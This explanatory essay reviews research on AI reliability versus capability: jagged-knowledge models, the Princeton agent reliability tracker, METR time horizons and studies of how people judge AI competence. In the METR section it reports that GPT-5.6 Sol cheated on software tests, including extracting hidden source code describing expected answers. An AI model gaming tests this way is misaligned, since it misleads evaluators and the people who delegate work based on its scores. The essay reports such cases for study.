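Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into the AI's large gaps more often than a simple average suggests, because large gaps contain more tasks, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

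Suppose *q* is 1. A test with one question per gap would give an average error of 5/6, or 0.83, so the AI would look worth adopting. But the user's average error is 6.8/6, or 1.13, so she is worse off if she relies on it everywhere. The table shows her results in this example, along with two changes that would help her.

| Situation | Average error | Value per task |
|---|---|---|
| What the test suggests | 0.83 | +0.17 |
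| User relies on the AI for every task | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| User can see the error on each task and uses the AI for the best 43% | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| AI knows twice as many points and user relies on it for every task | 0.57 | +0.43 |

In the main version of the model, the known points fall at random with density *λ*. The average gap is then 1/*λ*, but the average gap that users experience is exactly twice as long, which gives an expected error of 1/(3*λ*). A user who cannot tell good regions from bad ones should therefore adopt the AI only if

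*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*).

A test with one question per gap would underestimate the error by half. Companies that rely on it will sometimes adopt an AI that makes their workers worse off.

The factor of two depends on how the test samples tasks, and the bias would disappear if it drew them in the same proportions as users do. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) gives a more general condition. An organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the tasks it most often gives the AI are the ones the AI handles worst. A company whose work falls in the AI's strong areas could get better results than the benchmark score indicates. Gans therefore wants providers to publish results by type of task, so that buyers can weight them by their own work. Koyejo (2026) adds that benchmarks usually weight every question equally, so an invoice test might count a missed $50 fake and a missed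 $50,000 fake as one error each.

In this model, calibration means the user can see the expected error on each task before deciding whether to use the AI. She can then use it on the short spans and near the ends of the long ones, and do the rest some other way. In the bridge example, this turns a loss of 0.13 per task into a gain of 0.24 without making the AI more capable. A warning that correctly identifies the bad cases can therefore justify using an AI that would be a mistake to use blindly. If the warning requires a costly check, Gans finds that the check is worth most when the AI is almost good enough to use without it, much as in the invoice example.

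Without such a warning, users have to learn the AI's weak spots from experience. They can learn them fairly quickly if their tasks follow a few templates, but slowly if the tasks vary in many ways, because success on one task is then weak evidence of success on the next. Experience can also mislead them after an upgrade. A lawyer who stopped using an AI for contracts after two bad answers won't find out that the new version handles contracts well. Gans calls this the abstention trap, and the lawyer may gain nothing from the improvement until she tries the AI on contracts again.

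In the model, scaling up the AI adds known points, which reduces the average error. Doubling the points in the bridge example shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and our user now gains from relying on the AI everywhere. But 80% of her tasks still fall in the long spans, where the average error is still four times as large as in the short ones. Someone with half her tolerance for error would still lose 0.13 per task. Average scores can therefore rise while surprising failures continue, especially for people with more at stake.

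The unevenness persists because the model adds new knowledge as haphazardly as it added the old. A developer could instead target the worst gaps. One extra point in the middle of each 8-metre span would cut the user's average error from 1.13 to 0.60, while one in the middle of each 2-metre span would cut it only to 1.10. Both changes would improve the score equally on a test with one question per gap, so developers competing on that score have little reason to fix the worst gaps first.

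### Keeping the person working

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider an employer who has to motivate an employee. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employee can learn about the options if she makes the effort. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives a reason to want that effort. AI systems often do badly in unusual circumstances, such as when other drivers behave erratically.

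If a loan officer spends a day investigating an applicant and the AI then overrules her, she has little reason to investigate the next one. Athey and colleagues find that an employer who wants her effort is more likely to let her make the decision, even though her choices may differ from the employer's. Such an employer also invests less in the AI's reliability and may adopt a biased AI.

A simple example (not taken from their paper) shows how it can make sense to prefer a less reliable AI. An AI finds the right decision on 75% of loans and gives no answer on the rest. A loan officer has to investigate before she knows whether the AI will have an answer. Investigating costs her $2 of effort, succeeds nine times in ten and earns her a $10 bonus if her finding settles the loan. Her expected bonus is 0.25 × 0.9 × $10 = $2.25, which is more than $2, so she investigates. Together they get 97.5%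 of the loans right.

If an upgrade raises the share of loans the AI gets right to 85%, her expected bonus falls to $1.35 and she stops investigating. The bank now gets 85% of its loans right, and the AI would have to reach 97.5% on its own to make up for the loss of her investigations.

The bank has better options than keeping the old AI, though. A $15 bonus would get the employee to work again alongside the new one, and together they would get 98.5% of loans right. The AI could also flag in advance the loans it can't handle, so that she would investigate only those. A deliberately worse AI makes sense only if the employer can do neither, perhaps because pay is fixed or because nobody can tell in advance, or even afterwards, whether her work or the AI's output decided the loan.

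### What the sums leave out

Someone has to estimate *p* separately, but the break-even formula can be used to work out how much evidence to ask for. Under the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, it takes about 3(*B* + *L*)/*B* trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that an AI is above the threshold. That is roughly 300 invoices when a mistake costs $10,000 and 30,000 when it costs $1 million. A company that skips the trials and relies on its impression of the AI may badly misjudge *p*. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI hand over too much, while those who underestimate it do more by hand and miss some of the gains.

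Errors may also be correlated. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss the same 20%. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who redoes a task is unaffected by the AI's wrong answer, which is optimistic if the worker has just read that answer.

Mistakes can also come all at once. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time will pay about 10 fake invoices in 10,000. The company can absorb a loss of $100,000 spread over a year, but a fraudster who discovers what fools the AI may send all 10 in one afternoon, and then another thousand. The formulas average over many decisions, so they don't distinguish losses spread over time from a sudden run of losses that bankrupts the company. Gans partly addresses this by extending the model so that large errors do disproportionate harm. Users with little at stake then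 prefer the AI with the better average, while users with a lot at stake may prefer one with a worse average and fewer extreme failures.

The loss *L* may also fall on someone else. Suppose a landlord uses an AI to screen tenants, and a right decision is worth $100 to him. Wrongly rejecting a good tenant costs him $100 in lost rent, but costs the tenant $10,000 because she has to stay in a hotel and move further from her job. For the landlord, an AI that is right 51% of the time is good enough. If he also had to bear her loss, it would need to be right about 99% of the time. He also has little reason to check it. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a check that caught 80% of its errors would be worth 80 cents per decision to him, and about $80 to him and the tenant together. The law can change his calculation by making him compensate her, but only if she can find out that the AI was wrong.

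## Has the reliability of AI systems risen as fast as their capability?

Reliability has risen more slowly than capability on most of the measures researchers have tried, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The break-even formula uses only the average chance that the AI is right, so it leaves out how the AI's errors are distributed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

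Suppose an agent that handles refund requests has a 90% chance of getting any request right, independently on each attempt. If a tester gives it the same request eight times, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, since the chance of eight failures is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. But the chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success pass@8 and the chance of eight successes pass^8. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can run eight attempts through a set of tests and keep one that works, but not to a customer whose refund request gets only one attempt.

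A second agent always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on a tenth, and all ten kinds are equally common.

| Agent | Average accuracy | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every request | 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always right on nine kinds, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent looks better when judged by its best performance, but the second is easier to manage because staff can take over the one kind of request it gets wrong.

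Errors also compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job, it finishes a 100-step job 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The same improvement adds less than one percentage point to the score on a benchmark of single steps and more than 50 points on a benchmark of whole jobs. An agent can also get this benefit by fixing its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, it finishes about as many jobs as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right.

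### Fifteen agents, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

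The team took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing on repeated runs. If it succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1 for consistency, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its results are just as consistent. The team also measured whether the agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of computing each time.

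Robustness is how well the agent copes with changed conditions. The researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed data formats, then divided the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its original accuracy. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when its instructions are reworded scores 0.75.

To measure predictability, the team had the agent rate its confidence after each task. They measured the calibration of these ratings and their discrimination, which is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance at telling successes from failures. A company that wants an agent to finish the easy cases and pass on the rest needs discrimination as well as calibration. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always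 claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use its confidence to decide which cases it should pass on.

The researchers define safety narrowly, as how often the agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm results. They used another AI model to judge this. They left safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

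Rabanser and colleagues found small overall gains in reliability over 24 months of releases, mostly on τ-bench, whose tasks are more tightly structured than GAIA's. Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common safety violation on τ-bench. Most agents already coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded their instructions. Consistency hardly improved, and agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

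In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily tuned language models had become less reliable in some respects, partly because they gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering. In the more recent Princeton results, larger models generally have better calibration, robustness and safety. But smaller models are often at least as consistent, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one.

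### Is the gap real?

The scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* make the headline look less clear-cut. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two. The 63-point range in accuracy can't be compared directly with the 18-point range in reliability, because the scales differ. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six and still scores 0.69 for reliability, so the other agents had much less room to improve on its reliability than on its accuracy.

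Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but less dramatically, when agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. From the weakest agent to the best, the accuracy shortfall shrinks by a factor of 4.2 (from 83.3 points to 20.0) and the reliability shortfall by a factor of 2.4 (from 0.31 to 0.13). This comparison isn't exact either, because the accuracy shortfall is the share of tasks failed, while the reliability shortfall combines several different things.

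The parts of the score are more informative than the total. The table compares the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 57.9 points |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

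More than three quarters of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, and some of that is probably accuracy counted again. The predictability score is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent always claims to be 100% sure, its score equals its accuracy. An overconfident agent can therefore raise its predictability score by getting more tasks right, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

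Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent recognises its own failures. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one ties for the lowest score. Outcome consistency doesn't always rise with accuracy either. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 and the next ten between 0.55 and 0.73, but the least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly.

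Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in reliability. One agent gets 52.8% of tasks right and has an overall reliability of 0.73, while another gets 50.3% right and scores 0.80. That difference in reliability is more than a third of the whole range on the tracker.

The team has already corrected the study once. Its first formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. In *New Paper*, a post about that first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The tracker now shows 55% to 87%, although the final version also includes newer models. The early figures alone make agents look much more erratic than they are.

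The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. One file contained the correct answer, some file names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and copies of the answers were online. Such leaks can inflate consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that looks up the answer will probably give the same one every time.

Even after these corrections, the evidence comes from two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. On τ-bench, an agent's average outcome consistency falls by 0.025 if it succeeds four times instead of five on a single task, so small differences between models mean little. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The study doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026, or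 anything later.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, fixes a success rate and measures how long a task a model can complete at that rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first times skilled people on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

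The values for three models, as they stood in February 2026, show how far apart the two horizons can be.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time (its 50% horizon) grew about 200-fold, and the length it can complete 80% of the time grew about 100-fold. Both doubled roughly every five months, which fits METR's description of the two trends as very similar. But an employer who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time could give Opus 4.6 only tasks that take a person about an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon.

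The 80% horizon seems to be about a year behind the 50% horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of an hour falls between the two, so it could do four times in five what the best models of early 2025 could do about half the time.

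Nobody knows whether the same holds at 99%. If Opus 4.6 had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was much shorter, which suggests that some short tasks were hard for it. Extending a logistic curve through the two measured points, on a logarithmic scale of task length, gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. Two plausible curves give estimates that differ by a factor of almost 90. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation.

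A 50% horizon also combines the behavior of the two kinds of agent in the refund example. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A company could plan around the first two groups if it knew in advance which tasks belonged to them.

### Where the measurements run out

The longest horizons are rough estimates. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, and Lee reports that by April its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours or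 longer.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the model's estimated 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Someone delegating real work would presumably use the 11.3-hour estimate, since an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the work.

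Most of METR's tasks are also easier to score than ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can check every answer, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters most for reliability, because an agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often try something else and still pass, whereas a wrong payment in real work may be irreversible.

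METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes exponential progress in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

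OpenAI's internal results are more modest than METR's horizons. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but although the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled, the failure rate fell by only 30%, from 77% to 54%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

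Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters who extend METR's trend overestimate what AI can do in real jobs. He finds that the gap widens at the 80% success level, where OpenAI's results improved far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates for its own work, so we can't infer from them how agents perform elsewhere. Still, an agent that completes fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks at the company that built it is unlikely to complete half of 16-hour tasks in ordinary work.

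### Will reliability catch up by itself?

This evidence could mean that reliability follows capability after a delay, so nobody needs to work on it separately. METR's two horizons and the close correlation on the Princeton tracker both fit this reading well. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". On this view, long tasks test reliability, because an agent can't finish a hundred steps if it keeps making errors it doesn't notice.

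An agent that is almost always right also has to be consistent. If its average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the minimum rises to 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect agent, but they think current agents are too far from perfect for it to help. They think the pattern of an agent's failures would matter until it was right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, if it made high-stakes decisions on its own. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

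Their post also acknowledges that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Their data can't confirm this expectation because it concerns future progress.

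At moderate success rates, there is good evidence that reliability follows capability after a delay. The evidence is much weaker for discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, because the most accurate agent on the tracker is among the worst at it. Poor discrimination matters less when a person reviews everything the agent does. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant, but a company would be unwise to let it handle refunds without review.

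Neither research group ran enough trials to show that an agent meets the 99.9% standard, which would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. In the τ-bench part of the Princeton study, each agent had 130 ordinary runs. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, a perfect score on those runs would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%, and even that assumes that five runs of the same task are independent trials. A perfect score on METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model would rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

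## What do people go by when they judge whether an AI is competent?

Most people who use an AI have never seen its reliability scores, and those scores cover only a few kinds of work. These users judge the AI by a handful of its answers, what they have heard about it, and what they know about competence in other people. Two well-known findings about these judgments seem to contradict each other.

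### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which nearly 2,400 people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first study, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used real application files to predict how past students had done compared with their classmates. A model made the same predictions from the same information. Before betting, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and learned how each student had really done. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or went straight to the bet. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

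The model was the better bet in every study. Its predictions for the business students missed by about 22 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants. When the task was to rank US states by air passengers, people made almost twice as much error as the model. Yet people who had watched the model work bet on it less often than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both forecasters in action, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen its predictions. (In one of the four studies that tested this, the difference for that group was small enough to be chance.)

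Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Each prediction within five percentile points earned a dollar, and the model would have earned only $1.78 out of $10. The participants would have earned even less, $1.38, but seeing their own mistakes hardly changed their confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.7 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be chance. People who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in it and in the human, and most of them then bet on the human.

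*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight adjustment can't improve accuracy much, so people seem to value having some control over the result for its own sake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the truth), and let them guess again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier experiment. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way towards the advice and the second group 30%. The label had a similar effect when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find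 another. The team also asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

The two findings are compatible because the people guessing weights never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In the betting studies, too, participants had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model perform. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms, then lose more confidence in them after ordinary errors than they would in a person.

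People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When people chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. But Logg and colleagues found that this preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, which made their forecasts less accurate. It may therefore be harder for a company to get its specialists to use a good model than to get the public to use it.

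### Which jobs people want a machine to do

Some later studies found that people prefer AI, and others that they prefer humans. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require treating someone as an individual. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions were met, and humans by 0.50 when either wasn't.

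MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example of a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, so people resist AI there even though, according to the article, it has proved at least as good as human experts. People can also disagree about the same task. A recruiter may consider sorting CVs impersonal work that a machine does well, while the applicants consider it very personal.

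The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the tasks at the median for perceived capability and again at the median for the need for personal treatment. Positive numbers in the table mean people preferred the AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

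Perceived capability made a bigger difference than the need for personal treatment. Among tasks with less need for personal treatment, preference for the AI was 0.90 lower when it seemed less capable. Among tasks where the AI seemed more capable, preference for it was 0.56 lower when the need for personal treatment was greater. But results varied a great deal between studies. Even when the AI seemed more capable and the task had less need for personal treatment, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so people in such a study could well prefer the human.

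This evidence has two limitations. A separate group of coders rated how capable the AI was at each kind of task, rather than the participants, so the analysis links people's preferences to other people's opinions of AI. Every included article also dates from 2022 or earlier, so nearly all of the participants had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mild average preference against AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

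The two conditions also explain differences between tasks better than they explain the original aversion result. In the admissions study, everyone did the same task, and only their experience of the model differed. Seeing the model make errors presumably made people think it less capable, as the confidence ratings suggest. But the theory doesn't explain why the participants' own larger errors did so little to lower their confidence in themselves.

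### From one answer to the next

People deciding whether to give a chatbot a new task usually have to go by other tasks they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of inference. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked again about the first. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, in two standard benchmarks.

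For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that the researchers could train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict. BERT predicted that people would update more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would make people doubt the AI on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change their view of the AI's arithmetic. One participant explained an estimate by writing, "This question is just math, it should know".

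That assumption is sensible for a person but may not hold for an AI, and then a better model can give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may conclude that the first is good at arithmetic and the second is good at mathematics, and so rely on the second for single-variable calculus, which it can't do.

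If she has 100 questions of each kind, she gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If she gains *B* from each right answer and loses *L* from each wrong one, her total gain is 100*B* with the first model and 200*B* − 100*L* with the second. The better model therefore leaves her worse off whenever *L* is greater than *B*.

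To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match what eight models could do. The score rises with confidence in questions the model gets right and with doubt about questions it gets wrong. The columns below weight wrong answers differently. The 50% column suits a user who would hand over any question the model is more likely than not to get right, and the 99% column suits a user for whom a mistake is 99 times as bad as a right answer is good.

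| Model | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%, below even Alpaca, a small and much less capable model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The result is weaker than it sounds. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. Alpaca's score of 0.392 means that people would give it about a 61% chance of answering those questions correctly, and GPT-4's score of 0.379 means about 62% or 63%. The scores come from 500 random pairs of questions, and the published table has no margins of error. The researchers also used BERT to simulate people's beliefs, based on a survey that didn't name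 any model, rather than asking real users what they expected of each one.

The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so at 99% GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer. In an invented example, GPT-4 would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and Alpaca would get 600 wrong. If users gave GPT-4 62% of the questions it would get wrong, and gave Alpaca 61% of the questions it would get wrong, they would receive 124 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 366 from Alpaca. They would be much safer with GPT-4, despite its lower score.

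People seem to have been no better at guessing where GPT-4 would fail than where Alpaca would. GPT-4 gave more right answers, which raised people's expectations of it in general, including on the questions it couldn't answer. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones fail on different questions, so the exact scores don't apply to them. But the same problem could arise with any model whose successes lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong.

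### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People may misjudge AI partly because they judge it as they would a student. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. People assume that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI, so they change their opinion of it most when it fails at something people find easy or succeeds at something people find hard.

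This reasoning works well for human students. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. If a teacher initially thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, a single answer should change her estimate as follows.

| The student's answer | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Right on an easy question | 55% |
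| Wrong on an easy question | 9% |
| Right on a hard question | 75% |
| Wrong on a hard question | 33% |

A mistake on an easy question is much stronger evidence that a student is weak than a mistake on a hard one, because strong students almost never get easy questions wrong. But a teacher can draw that conclusion only if she knows which questions are easy for that student. If the student were equally likely to get every question right, however hard other people found it, the teacher should treat both mistakes alike.

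In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave GPT-3.5, an early version of ChatGPT, 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults they recruited online. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. Difficulty had almost no relation to which questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, and the model failed about a fifth of the questions at every level.

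They then paid 1,133 other people to predict how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on these questions. For every 10 points of extra difficulty, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants evidently knew that an AI differs somewhat from a person, but they made only half the adjustment needed. As the theory predicts, their estimates for other questions fell further after they saw a failure on an easier question and rose further after they saw a success on a harder one.

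Another experiment gave people more chance to correct this through experience. For 60 rounds, 117 participants chose either a human or an AI to answer mathematics questions of two kinds, and saw after each round whether their choice had answered correctly. Humans got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. They could expect 14.4 right answers out of 20 if they used humans for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, compared with 13.2 if they used the AI for everything.

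Dreyfuss and Raux varied how human the AI seemed. One version had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, while the other was a "black box" with no human features. When the AI was human-like, 34% of participants gave it all the questions, compared with 15% for the black box. Only 55% found the best split with the human-like AI, compared with 73% with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction makes sense. People who think of the AI as a kind of person would probably assume that if it beats humans at hard questions, it must also beat them at easy ones.

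Most people in both groups got it right, but the researchers had sorted the questions into two colours and reported each result immediately. A doctor or lawyer rarely gets cases labelled by how well the AI handles them, and may learn that an answer was wrong only months later, or never.

Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot on the website ParentData.org. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but one was closer to what a person might have said. In the researchers' hypothetical example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install a car seat is unhelpful but still about car seats, while an answer about the best baby food is bizarre.

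Parents who saw the stranger errors lost more trust in Dewey. Of these parents, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human errors. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, so the effect on actual use depends on about 20 people.

The researchers think these parents overreacted, since Dewey gave mostly useful answers despite its odd mistakes. The ratings don't quite prove that, because although both kinds of answer were equally useless to the parent who asked, a bizarre one might still be a better sign of trouble elsewhere. Strange errors are also easy to notice. Anyone who asks about car seats will spot an answer about baby food, while a wrong answer that sounds reasonable may go unnoticed, like the convincing fake invoices. People may therefore lose the most trust over the errors that are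 easiest to catch.

### Signs of competence that aren't about accuracy

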